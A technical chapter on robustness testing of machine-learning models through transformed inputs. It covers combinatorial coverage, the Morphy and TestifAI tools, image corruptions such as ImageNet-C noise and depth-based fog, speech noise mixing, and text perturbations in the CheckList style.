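Combinatorial testing of ordinary software usually asks for more. It treats each function as a switch and requires, for every pair of switches, a test with both on, a test with both off, and a test with each one on alone. Six altered copies of each source item, plus the source item itself, can satisfy this for 13 functions:

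1. Assign each function to a different set of four out of the six copies. There are 15 such sets, which is enough.
2. Any two of the sets share at least two copies, so some copy has both edits.
3. Because the sets differ and are the same size, each contains a copy that the other lacks.
4. The source item has neither edit.

This takes only 1,200 transformed items for all 200 photographs, but the average copy has almost nine edits. That many edits to a face may make the person unrecognizable, although turning on nine options in a word processor is harmless. A tester who works with images or text should therefore apply at most two or three edits to each item, even though the test will then need more items.

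The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the conditions into factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests that alter both a picture and a question about it. Suppose there are four kinds of image change and four kinds of text change, each at five severities, giving 20 image variants and 20 text variants. If each list of variants is one factor, 2-way coverage needs all 20 × 20 = 400 combinations. If kind and severity are separate factors, 25 combinations can be enough, but they may not include, say, the densest fog paired with the most heavily misspelt question.

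### When order matters and which combinations are impossible

Zhu and colleagues say that functions for face images are often commutative (their order makes no difference) and idempotent (applying one twice has the same effect as applying it once). These properties would reduce the number of distinct combinations, but some of their own 13 functions are exceptions. If one function makes the hair black and another makes it blond, the hair presumably ends up the colour applied last. Their moustache function adds a moustache or removes one, so a second application may undo the first.

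Order matters for photographs too. Blurring a noisy picture smooths out the noise, but noise added after blurring stays sharp. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2022) therefore tests speckled noise and rotation in both orders. Larger combinations can have too many orders to test them all, so the orders have to be sampled. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) uses six image corruptions and aims for about 30 test conditions at each size of combination. It tests all 30 ordered pairs, two orders for each of the 15 sets of four corruptions, five orders for each of the six sets of five, and 30 of the 720 possible orders of all six.

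A test of operational robustness often doesn't require this work, because the condition fixes the order. Fog lies between the sign and the camera, blur arises in the lens, noise in the sensor, and compression comes last. The functions should run in that order, which leaves 78 pairs rather than 156. Both orders are worth testing only if both occur in use, for example if one phone crops a picture before compressing it and another crops it afterwards.

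Other combinations cannot occur. A bald head has no fringe or hair colour, which rules out four pairs of the face-editing functions. A head has only one of the three hair colours, which rules out three more. Removing these seven pairs, only 9% of the 78, reduces the 15,600 second-order items to 14,200. The effect on larger sets is much greater, because an impossible pair rules out every set that contains it. Only 2,303 of the 8,191 sets remain, which reduces the number of items from 1,638,200 to 460,600. It is therefore worth listing the impossible pairs before generating larger sets.

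### What single conditions fail to reveal

Testing conditions separately lets the tester tell what caused a failure. Bench-C applies one corruption at a time for this reason, though *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* acknowledges that mixed corruptions might be closer to some real uses.

Testing conditions together is useful because their effects don't always add up. A classifier might cope with fog and with motion blur, yet fail on a photo of a sign taken from a moving car in fog. Testing each condition separately would miss this. Conditions can also interact when each is harmful alone. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. For one of them, OpenVLA, changed lighting and a changed viewpoint could each cause failure. When both were present, correcting only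 the lighting lowered the estimated risk of failure by 0.04 and correcting only the viewpoint lowered it by 0.19, but correcting both lowered it by 0.86. An engineer who corrected the lighting first would have wrongly concluded that it hardly mattered. In a second model, π₀.₅, the effects mostly did add up, so a tester can't assume that one model's interactions carry over to another.

### The strategies in Morphy

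Morphy is a Java program that automates datamorphic testing. The tester writes the transformation functions and the correctness checks. Morphy applies them, runs the software being tested, and records the function and source item that produced each transformed item. Zhu and colleagues built three families of strategies into Morphy.

*Combination* strategies generate the sets counted above. To cover every set of functions, Morphy applies each function in turn to everything generated so far and adds the results to the collection. If each function takes one input, the collection doubles each time, so 13 functions turn 200 source items into 1,638,400 items, including the originals. Functions of two inputs produce many test cases even at the first order. Taking midpoints of 100 random points gave 10,000 test cases, although nearly half must be duplicates, since the midpoint of $a$ and $b$ is also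 the midpoint of $b$ and $a$.

Applying one function at a time can be enough. Zhu and colleagues tested a program that classifies three side lengths as an equilateral, isosceles or scalene triangle, or as not a triangle. They used four source items and 20 functions, such as swapping two sides or setting one to zero. The source items and the 80 first-order items made from them met all 14 requirements in Glenford Myers's textbook for testing such a program. Myers reported that highly qualified programmers met 7.8 on average. But this is a small program with exact rules, so the result is little evidence of how conditions interact in a neural network.

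*Exploration* strategies look for the borders between classes by repeated halving, as in the midpoint search described earlier. Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, define the result as a set of pairs of inputs. The two inputs in each pair are at most a chosen distance apart, but the classifier puts them in different classes. Halving narrows a gap from 1 to below 0.001 in ten model runs. They evaluated the strategies on 10 hand-written classifiers and 48 trained models whose inputs were lists of features. Averaging two photographs produces a double exposure, so photographs would need a different midpoint function.

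*Optimisation* strategies use a genetic algorithm. The source items form the first population, the functions produce new members, and a fitness score guides the selection of members for the next round.

### Predicting larger combinations from pairs

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) runs every test with one or two functions and predicts the results for three or four. Each test consists of transforming a dataset's items at one combination of severities and measuring the model's accuracy on them. With three functions and six levels each, where level 0 turns the function off, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 tests. One has every function off, 15 use one function, 75 use two and 125 use all three. (If the order of the functions mattered, there would be 916.) The tester runs the 91 tests that use at most two functions and predicts the results of the other 125.

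The simplest way to predict accuracy under combined functions is to multiply the accuracies under each function alone. In an example from the paper, three functions applied separately give accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so all three together should give 0.504 if they act independently. The product needs correcting when the model already makes errors on unaltered items. For example, the road-sign classifier gets 95% right in clear weather and 86% in fog. If a second function had no effect, accuracy under it would also be 95%, and the product would be 0.86 × 0.95 = 82%, although the true accuracy under both would still be 86%. Dividing the product by the clear-weather accuracy removes this error. Even then, the same difficult items may fail under both conditions, which would make the combined accuracy higher than predicted.

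Arif and colleagues provide a statistical test for independence, but their tool instead trains a *random forest* of 100 decision trees on the results for one and two functions. Each training example records the severities and whether the model got one item right. The forest then estimates the share of right answers for a new choice of severities. To save more model runs, the tool processes items in batches of 100 and stops a test early once the batch scores settle.

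They tried this on five tasks. The accuracies below are for unaltered items. The savings are for the first three functions in each row, compared with running all 216 tests.

| Task | Model and accuracy | Functions | Model runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5, 98.4% | Brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear | 73% |
| Small photographs of objects | WideResNet, 94.7% | Shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast | 62% |
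| Objects in road scenes | YOLOv11, 82.2% | Translation, scale, contrast, brightness | 73% |
| German traffic signs | CNN-SE, 97.6% | Darkening, codec error, blur, exposure | 83% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | RoBERTa, 91.2% | Synonyms, typing errors, contractions, punctuation | 58% |

Arif and colleagues summarise the saving as 60 to 80% and the error in aggregate accuracy as below 7%. For single tests, more than 90% of the predictions were within 10 points of the measured accuracy, but this count includes the 91 tests on which the forest had trained. The 27 tests in which all three functions act at level 3 or above are a harder check, because the forest had not trained on any of them. The largest error in this group's average accuracy was 10.9 points. Errors were larger and more variable for digits and traffic signs than for the other tasks.

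Decision trees may explain part of the error. Each tree predicts by averaging results from its training data, so the forest can never predict an accuracy below the lowest one in that data. If every pair of functions leaves at least 70% of answers right and all three together leave 30%, the forest will still predict 70% or more. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their method can misjudge effects that appear only with three or more functions. They suggest running a modest number of such tests directly, and the severe triples are the obvious ones to choose.

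With four functions, a larger share of the tests could be skipped, because only 171 of the 1,296 use two functions or fewer. The average error was about the same as with three functions. Arif and colleagues also compared their selection with the same number of tests chosen at random from the whole range. Starting with single functions and pairs gave more accurate predictions on all five tasks.

Adding up the severities is a poor way to decide which combinations are too extreme to test. Arif and colleagues assessed two altered versions of the same road scene, both with severities totalling 10. They judged the version with levels 1, 1, 3 and 5 probably valid, and the version with levels 1, 4, 5 and 0 probably invalid. A tester who discarded everything above a fixed total would lose some usable items and keep some unusable ones.

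## Writing transformations for images, sensors and sound

Some transformation functions for photographs take a few lines of code and need only the photograph. Others also need the distance to every object, a second photograph of the scene or a trained neural network. These extra inputs can make the result more realistic, but they also introduce errors.

### Formulas that change pixel values

ImageNet-C uses the best-known set of simple functions. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) wrote 15 corruption functions with five severities each. They applied all 75 versions to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, which gave 3.75 million corrupted images.

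| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, low resolution, saving the file |

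The functions vary details at random where possible, so two foggy images at the same severity have different clouds. Developers can run checks during development with four extra functions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) without using the 15 in the test.

Most of the functions are short. The settings below come from YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of the original code, and apply to images more than 64 pixels wide. Gaussian noise takes four steps:

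1. Divide all pixel values by 255, so that they lie between 0 and 1.
2. Look up the noise level $\sigma$ for the chosen severity: 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38.
3. Add to every value its own random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
4. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, then multiply by 255.

At severity 3, a typical pixel value changes by about 46 on the scale of 0 to 255. Because of step 4, noise can only brighten a black pixel, which ends up 39 levels brighter on average at severity 5. White pixels get darker, so heavy noise also lowers the contrast.

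Fog takes a little more work:

1. Divide all pixel values by 255.
2. Generate a cloud pattern $P$ with values between 0 and 1. The *diamond-square algorithm* does this by starting from a coarse grid, setting each midpoint to the average of its neighbours plus a random amount, and repeating on ever finer grids with ever smaller random amounts.
3. Add $c\,P$ to the image, where $c$ is 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5 or 3, depending on the severity.
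4. Multiply by $m/(m+c)$, where $m$ is the brightest value in the original image, and then by 255.

If the original contains a white pixel, then $m = 1$, and a pixel with value $x$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+c}\,x + \frac{c}{1+c}\,P.$$

At severity 1 the result is 40% photograph and 60% cloud, and at severity 5 it is 25% photograph. Severities 3 and 4 have the same $c$ and differ only in how quickly the random amounts shrink, which makes the cloud at severity 4 patchier but no denser.

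Even a simple transformation can give misleading results if the tester applies it at the wrong stage. Suppose a camera takes pictures of 896 × 896 pixels, and the system shrinks them to 224 × 224 for the classifier by averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels. If the tester adds independent noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ to each pixel before shrinking, the averaging reduces it to 0.02, whereas noise added afterwards stays at 0.08. Real sensor noise arises before shrinking, so the tester should add it there.

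Saving the files can also damage them. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, and they note that an image with Gaussian noise therefore has slight compression damage too. To keep this damage from affecting the comparison, a tester can resize and save the clean images in the same way, without adding the corruption.

Some pixel operations don't imitate any natural condition. In *Vision Checklist*, Du, Legastelois and colleagues (2022) cut a picture into square patches and then rotate, blur, shuffle or cover some of them. They want testers to state a hypothesis about the label beforehand, for example that a picture keeps its label when half of its patches, chosen at random, are rotated. This is a good habit for any transformation. In one of their examples, a plain background covers the centre of the picture and the model still gives the right answer. The model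 may have recognised what was left of the object, or it may have relied on the surroundings, which would be worrying.

### Fog that thickens with distance

The fog function in ImageNet-C ignores how far away things are. The standard optical model of daytime fog includes distance:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-b\,d}.$$

Here $J$ is the brightness of a pixel in the clear photograph, $I$ is its brightness in fog, $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself, $d$ is the distance from the camera to the object, and $b$ sets the density of the fog. The *transmission* $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with distance because each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, about 2% when $b = 0.02$ per metre. The second term is daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera.

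Now take two points on a sign, one on a white letter and one on the red background. Both are about the same distance away, so the second term cancels when we subtract one from the other:

$$I_1 - I_2 = t\,(J_1 - J_2).$$

The transmission is therefore also the fraction of the sign's contrast that remains. With $b = 0.02$, it is $e^{-0.2} = 0.82$ at 10 metres and $e^{-1} = 0.37$ at 50 metres. The ImageNet-C formula has the same form, except that $t$ is $1/(1+c)$ everywhere and the cloud pattern takes the place of $A$.

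| Distance to the sign | Contrast left with $b = 0.02$ | Contrast left in ImageNet-C's lightest fog |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 82% | 40% |
| 50 m | 37% | 40% |
| 100 m | 14% | 40% |

The simple function treats every object as if it were 46 metres away. This may matter little for a photograph of a single object, but a street contains signs at many distances.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the optical model to add fog to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. They set the fog's density by choosing the *visibility*, the distance at which the transmission falls to 5%. Solving $e^{-bd} = 0.05$ gives a visibility of $2.996/b$, or 150 metres for $b = 0.02$. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below one kilometre, so $b$ must be at least 0.003.

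The model assumes that $A$ is the same across the whole picture, which is reasonable by day but not at night, when headlights and streetlamps light up the fog around them. It also assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere. Colour is less of a problem because scattering in fog hardly depends on wavelength, so *SynFog* (2024), which describes a dataset of simulated foggy scenes, uses one coefficient for all visible light.

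The source photograph has to suit the model too. Fog looks wrong when added to a street in bright sun, because the shadows are sharp and the contrast is strong. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only photographs with an overcast sky. They also required the pixel from which their program estimates $A$ to show sky, because the program sometimes picked something else. Only 550 of the 3,475 photographs with detailed labels (16%) passed both checks. A tester who applies similar checks gets more realistic fog, but should also find out whether the remaining photographs show a representative mix of signs and streets.

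### Finding out how far away things are

An ordinary photograph doesn't record distances. Cityscapes has pairs of photographs from two cameras side by side, and nearby objects shift more between the two than distant ones. Sakaridis and colleagues turned these shifts into fog as follows:

1. Compute a depth for each pixel from its shift, the spacing of the cameras and their focal length.
2. Repair the depth map, which has large holes and errors. To do this, divide the photograph into about 2,000 small regions of similar colour and fit a flat plane to each region that has enough reliable depths. Give every other region the plane of a nearby region with a similar colour.
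3. Convert depth to distance from the camera.
4. Compute the transmission from the distance.
5. Smooth the transmission with a filter that respects the edges in the colour photograph.

Step 3 is easy to forget. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) notes that datasets commonly give depth measured straight ahead from the image plane, while the effect of fog depends on the full distance the light travels. For an object 30 degrees off to the side at a depth of 50 metres, that distance is 58 metres, so the transmission is 0.32 instead of 0.37. The error affects the road signs in this test because they stand at the side of the road.

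Step 5 causes a different fault. The filter follows the colours of the photograph, so it can copy a coloured pattern on a flat surface into the transmission map, as *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) found in Foggy Cityscapes. The fog then seems thicker over one colour than another, and on a road sign it could trace the letters. A revised version of the dataset reduces the fault by also using the outlines of labelled objects.

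The repairs seem worth some trouble. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a network on their foggy images to label every pixel as road, car, sign and so on, then tested it on real foggy photographs. It scored 37.8% on a measure of overlap with the correct regions, compared with 36.2% when they filled the holes with the nearest known depth and skipped the smoothing.

Fully simulated scenes avoid the problem because the simulator provides exact distances. SynFog and the 2019 work on purely synthetic data both use such scenes. The drawback is that the streets are artificial as well as the fog.

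A neural network can estimate depth in photographs from a single camera. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, checked how much accuracy this loses. They corrupted 1,280 images of scanned rooms, once using the true depths and once using estimates from a network called MiDaS, and measured another model's errors on both versions. The errors had a correlation of 0.79, so images that were hard with true depths were mostly hard with estimated ones too. The correlation doesn't show whether the errors were equally large on average, and results from rooms are weak evidence about distances of 100 metres.

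Distance is simpler to estimate for road signs, because they come in standard sizes. If a sign is 0.75 metres wide and appears 30 pixels wide in a photo taken with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, it is about $1200 \times 0.75 / 30 = 30$ metres away. The rest of the scene still needs depth estimates, but errors there matter less if the classifier relies mainly on the sign.

Depth improves other functions as well. When a camera moves sideways, near objects blur more than distant ones, and when it focuses on a near object, the background blurs. A function that blurs every pixel equally gets both effects wrong. Kar and colleagues wrote 20 corruptions, most of which use depth or a full three-dimensional model of the scene. They compared their focus effect with one from the commercial program Adobe After Effects on 200 images. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, clearly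 higher than for ImageNet-C's uniform blur. Their effect took little extra computing time, at 0.87 seconds for a batch of 128 images against 0.54 for uniform blur.

Choosing flat or depth-based corruptions can affect comparisons between models. Kar and colleagues found that a classifier trained with ANT did better than one trained with AugMix on the flat corruptions, but the two performed about equally on the depth-based ones.

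### Neural networks that edit the picture

DeepTest, a 2018 tool for testing steering networks, used fairly simple image transformations. Such transformations can darken a photograph, but they can't add the lit streetlamps of a night scene. DeepRoad, from the same year, used *generative adversarial networks* instead, in which one network produces pictures while a second tries to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Given a set of daytime scenes and a set of night scenes, such a system can learn to turn one into the other even if no street appears in both sets.

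In *SMET*, Ao and Pan (2021) combined several editors of this kind with ordinary image processing in one testing tool. They tested three networks that predict steering angle and three that predict speed with it. The table gives the share of image pairs in which each network broke the rule, out of 1,000 pairs for steering and 1,200 for speed.

| Edit | Rule | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Day to night | Steering angle changes by less than 5° | 13.5%, 16.8%, 17.3% |
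| Day to night and sunny to rainy | Steering angle changes by less than 5° | 45.5%, 47.1%, 46.9% |
| Different buildings at the roadside | Speed changes by less than 1 m/s | 19.3%, 14.4%, 19.9% |
| Pedestrian on the road | Speed falls | 74.2%, 76.9%, 77.6% |

Ao and Pan conclude that combined scenarios reveal more faults than simple ones. The steering results don't quite establish this, because they include no row for rain alone, and rain might account for nearly all of the increase. Applying two edits might also have damaged the images more than applying one. Ao and Pan acknowledge that their images may not match anything in reality and that a violation shows only a potential error. The pedestrian rule also has a problem, because a car that is already crawling or standing still has little reason to slow down.

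*Diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from pictures step by step, can make similar edits. To edit a photograph, the tester adds some noise to it and has the model remove the noise under an instruction such as "the same street in heavy fog". With more noise, the model can make larger changes to the weather, but also to everything else in the picture. The same methods can add glasses to a face or change its apparent age.

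Any learned editor can redraw parts of the picture that should stay the same. It may change a speed limit from 60 to 80, or make a traveller look like somebody else, and the label rule then gives the wrong answer. Pasting the original sign back into the edited picture would restore the number, but the sign would then be the only thing in the street without fog. The editor's training pictures can also introduce unwanted changes. If most of the foggy ones were taken in November, the editor may remove leaves from the trees as well as add fog, and either change could then cause a drop in accuracy.

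The optical model is usually the safer choice for fog when distances are available. A learned editor is more useful for night, wet roads and faces, which have no simple formula, but its output needs much more checking.

### Restyling one kind of object

Editing only part of the picture reduces these risks. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, developed a method that changes one concept, such as "road" or "grass", throughout a dataset:

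1. Run a ready-made segmentation network, which marks the pixels that belong to each concept. One of their two networks knows 182 concepts and the other 1,230.
2. Keep only pixels where the network is confident enough, and only images in which the concept covers at least 100 pixels.
3. Apply *style transfer* to those pixels. This gives them the colours and textures of another picture, such as snow or gravel, while roughly keeping the shapes.

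Each of the 14 styles has three example pictures, so that the results don't depend on one particular patch of snow. No step requires new training or labelling.

Santurkar and colleagues edited the pictures mainly to produce test cases for a method of repairing classifiers, but the edits also show what a classifier relies on. When they restyled the grass, one ImageNet classifier's accuracy on pictures of croquet balls fell by 25%, while its accuracy on collies didn't change. The classifier apparently used the lawn to recognise the ball. In the road-sign test, one could cover the road with snow and leave the sign untouched. If the classifier then changed its answer, it must have been using the road.

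The label rule fails when the restyled concept is what the classifier has to recognise. A dog with the texture of gravel may no longer be recognisable as a poodle. Santurkar and colleagues removed these cases by hand, including less obvious ones such as restyling "person" in pictures labelled "suit".

The repair experiments also included only concepts whose restyling lowered accuracy by at least 15% in three or more classes, so those cases can't show how often snow on the road causes mistakes. Realism is also limited, because style transfer makes the road look snowy without covering the kerb, and leaves the trees green unless the tester restyles them too.

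### Mixing noise into speech

For sound, the basic transformation is an addition. Let $s$ be a clean recording of speech and $n$ a recording of noise. The noisy version is $s + g\,n$, and the tester has to choose the gain $g$ to get the desired signal-to-noise ratio. If $P_s$ and $P_n$ are the average powers of the two recordings (the mean of the squared samples), multiplying the noise by $g$ multiplies its power by $g^2$. The ratio in decibels is therefore

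$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_s}{g^2 P_n},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
g = \sqrt{\frac{P_s}{P_n\,10^{\mathrm{SNR}/10}}}.$$

If the recordings have equal power and the tester wants a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, then $g = \sqrt{1/10} = 0.316$. For 20 decibels, $g$ is 0.1, and for 0 decibels it is 1, which leaves the noise unchanged.

Pauses lower the measured value of $P_s$. If half of a recording is silent, its average power is only half of the power during speech. The formula then makes the noise too quiet, and the ratio while the person is talking is 3 decibels higher than the label on the file. Measuring the power only during speech avoids this. A car's rumble usually does less harm than the babble of other voices at the same ratio, because much of it lies below the frequencies that carry most of the information in speech. If the sum exceeds the range of the file format, the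 tester should turn down the whole mixture, because cutting off the peaks would add a distortion that isn't in either recording.

Even a correct mixture of speech and noise doesn't capture how noise changes people's speech. People in a noisy room talk louder, raise their pitch and stretch their vowels, which is known as the *Lombard effect*. A tester can allow for the loudness by choosing a higher signal-to-noise ratio, but the voice is still that of somebody in a quiet studio. This could make the test too hard, because raised voices tend to be easier for people to understand in noise, or too easy, because a speech recogniser trained on calm voices may make more errors on raised ones.

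Mixing also leaves out the room's echoes. When a phone lies on a table, the microphone picks up the voice directly and again as echoes from the walls. The tester can imitate this by measuring how the room responds to a short click and applying that response to the clean speech before adding the noise. Ideally, each noise source also gets a response measured from its own position. The tester then has to run the phone's noise suppression and compression on the finished mixture, because that is what they receive in a real call.

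### Several sensors and successive frames

Many cars carry several cameras and a *lidar*, which measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses. Adding fog only to the camera images leaves the lidar data as if there were no fog. A system that combines the two can then rely on the lidar and will look more robust than it is.

In fog, a lidar pulse loses light on the way out and on the way back, so the strength of its echo is multiplied by $e^{-2bd}$. If $b$ is 0.02 for the laser light too, an object 50 metres away returns only 14% of the usual echo. A simple lidar function weakens every echo by this factor, deletes those too weak for the sensor to detect, and adds false echoes from droplets close to the car. To do this properly, the tester needs the recorded strength of each echo as well as its position.

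Whether a change should affect one sensor or all of them depends on where it arises.

| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Random details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | All, with the same density | Weaken, delete and add echoes | One cloud pattern for the whole scene |
| Added pedestrian | Every camera that would see the person | Add echoes from the body, delete those from behind it | Same person in the same place |
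| Dirt on a lens | That camera only | No change | Separate for each lens |
| Sensor noise | All | Small errors in distance | Independent for each sensor |

The last column is easy to get wrong. If the added fog differs between two neighbouring cameras' images of the same patch of air, a system that matches those images will encounter inconsistencies that real fog never produces. Giving both cameras identical noise is also a mistake, since real noise differs from one sensor to the next.

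Video transformations also need to look realistic from one frame to the next. Fog drifts slowly, so generating a new cloud for every frame makes it flicker. Dirt stays in the same place on the lens, while noise changes with each frame. ImageNet-P, the companion to ImageNet-C, contains sequences of more than 30 frames. In most of them, each frame is a slightly altered version of the previous one, so the picture gradually tilts, slides or brightens. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that when the picture gradually changed size, ResNet-18, a common classifier, gave a different answer from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time. Testing each frame separately could miss this instability, because a model that alternates between right and wrong answers may have the same accuracy as one that is always right on half the scenes and always wrong on the rest.

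Video compression uses the similarity between frames, so saving one photograph as a low-quality JPEG doesn't imitate it well. Kar and colleagues instead make a short clip from a single image by moving a virtual camera through the scene, then compress the clip and keep one damaged frame.

### Choosing the severity levels

Physical units are the best basis for severity when they exist. Sakaridis and colleagues made five versions of Foggy Cityscapes, with visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres, and SynFog uses the first three. Testers can compare these levels with weather records. If most foggy hours on a company's routes have visibility above 300 metres, they can give the thinner fog more weight. The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels works the same way for noisy speech, provided somebody has measured it in the cars or cafés where people will use the system.

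ImageNet-C's severity levels run from 1 to 5 and have no common unit. In YAMLE's version, the first fog level leaves 40% of the contrast in a large image but 83% in an image 32 pixels wide, because the code uses different settings for small images. An earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warns that results on such small images don't predict robustness on larger ones. The levels aren't comparable between corruptions either. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a vision model's internal representations, reports that Gaussian noise visibly lowers the accuracy of the image model CLIP from severity 3, but shot noise only from severity 4.

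To make levels more comparable, Kar and colleagues used *structural similarity*, a score that compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. For each of their corruptions with a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they adjusted the strength until the average score at each level matched in both sets. This makes it fairer to compare uniform blur with blur that depends on depth. But the score covers the whole image, and the digits on a distant speed-limit sign may occupy only a few dozen pixels. A slight blur can make those digits unreadable while barely changing the score.

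A tester could also increase the transformation's strength until a model's accuracy starts to fall. This quickly finds a range in which the test isn't trivial, but that model should not be one of those being compared.

All these methods need an upper limit on severity, because a transformation that is too strong removes the information the model needs to answer correctly. SwordBench leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because it often hides the object the model is supposed to recognise. For road signs, the limit depends on distance as well as fog. At a visibility of 50 metres, a sign 10 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast, but one 100 metres away keeps only 0.25%, which is less than one brightness level out of 255. A tester who applies the same fog to every photograph should therefore decide for each sign whether the model can still fairly be expected to answer "stop".

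## Writing transformations for natural-language text

Text can't be changed as gradually as an image. A program can thicken the fog in a photograph very slightly without changing the sign behind it. The smallest possible edit to text changes one character, and that is enough to turn "You may now turn left" into "You may not turn left". The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. "From here on, a left turn is fine" shares hardly any words with the first sentence but gives the same permission.

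Whether an edit keeps the right answer the same also depends on the task, so a label rule for text has to name the task as well as the transformation. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) points out that inserting random words into a text usually doesn't change its topic, but does change the right answer if the task is to judge its grammar. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) turns "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". This is a fair test for software that marks each word as a noun, verb or adjective, because "imponderable" can be a noun or an adjective and here it must be a noun, but it is useless for testing software that answers questions about the desk.

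### Eight kinds of change

| Change | Example | Usual label rule | Where the rule breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "thanks" → "thakns" | Keep the answer | "casual" → "causal" gives a different word |
| Spelling variant | "organized" → "organised" | Keep the answer | "gas meter" → "gas metre" |
| Synonym | "begin" → "start" | Keep the answer | "I suspect he is lying" → "I doubt he is lying" |
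| Paraphrase | "How do I renew my passport?" → "What are the steps for renewing a passport?" | Keep the answer | "Name two causes of the war" → "What caused the war?" |
| Changed name | A complaint about a flight to Cuba becomes one about a flight to Canada | Keep the answer if the task is to judge the mood | The question is "What is the capital of Cuba?" |
| Dialect or register | "I am unable to attend" → "Can't make it, sorry" | Keep the answer | The task is to judge how formal the message is |
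| Irrelevant sentence | Add "My sister lives in Leeds" to a complaint | Keep the answer | The task is to list the places mentioned |
| Negation | "They were afraid" → "They were not afraid" | Decide item by item | Any fixed rule |

Adding typing errors is a corruption function, since enough of them make a text unreadable. Gui and colleagues wrote separate functions for common misspellings ("difinately"), hitting a neighbouring key ("worf" for "word") and mistakes by software that reads scanned pages ("l1ke" for "like"). The tester should choose the one that matches how text reaches the system, and can set the severity by counting errors per hundred words in real messages. Discarding every misspelling that is itself a word would catch "causal" for "casual", but would also remove common slips such as "form" for "from".

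Two words may be synonyms in some sentences but not in others. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives "suspect" and "doubt" as an example of a synonym swap. The swap works in "I suspect his motives", but "I suspect he is lying" and "I doubt he is lying" have nearly opposite meanings. Changing a name can also break a sentence. If "Paul" replaces "Anna" in "Anna thanked Tom because she was tired", "she" no longer refers to anyone in the sentence.

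Text rewritten in a dialect needs to be checked by people who speak it. Otmakhova and colleagues had texts rewritten in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, in which "He would not say no" became "He dun wan say no". One rewritten review praised a film's "big, colourful characters only". Here "only" adds emphasis, but the language model Claude 3.5 tended to interpret it as a limitation, and therefore as criticism. A checker from elsewhere might have made the same mistake and relabelled the review as negative, so the researchers recruited people in Singapore to check the Singlish texts.

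Otmakhova and colleagues negate "They were afraid of the robots" in several ways, using "not afraid", "afraid of none", "seldom afraid", "fearless" and "not unafraid", which roughly restores the original meaning. When people relabelled the negated items, the correct answer had changed for 53% of the film reviews, 49% of the sentences that tested whom a pronoun refers to, and 41% of the dialogues that tested for contradictions. Applying a single rule to every item, whether keeping the label or reversing it, would therefore have been wrong about half the time.

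### The three test types of CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned changes like these into a testing method called CheckList. The tester draws a grid whose rows are capabilities the task needs, such as vocabulary, negation, names and the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test.

A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple items with known answers that tests a single skill. The tester usually writes the items from a template, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and fills the gaps from word lists. Google's commercial sentiment analysis service got 76.4% of such negated sentences wrong. These items don't come from an existing dataset, but they are useful alongside transformed items.

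In an *invariance test*, the tester changes an item in a way that should not change the correct answer and checks that the prediction stays the same. Replacing place names in tweets to airlines changed 20.8% of the Google service's predictions. To exclude trivial shifts, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted class changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

A *directional expectation test* specifies how the output should change. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its score more positive by more than 0.1. The Google service failed this test in 34.6% of cases.

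Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text. As with the fog equation, a program that always gives the same answer passes them, but it would fail a minimum functionality test.

Some of the failure rates need careful reading. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, misjudged 94.6% and 81.8% of plainly neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian," mostly because they had no neutral category. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained them only on positive and negative reviews and treated middling probabilities as "neutral". The commercial services were 2019 versions, so their exact rates are now of historical interest.

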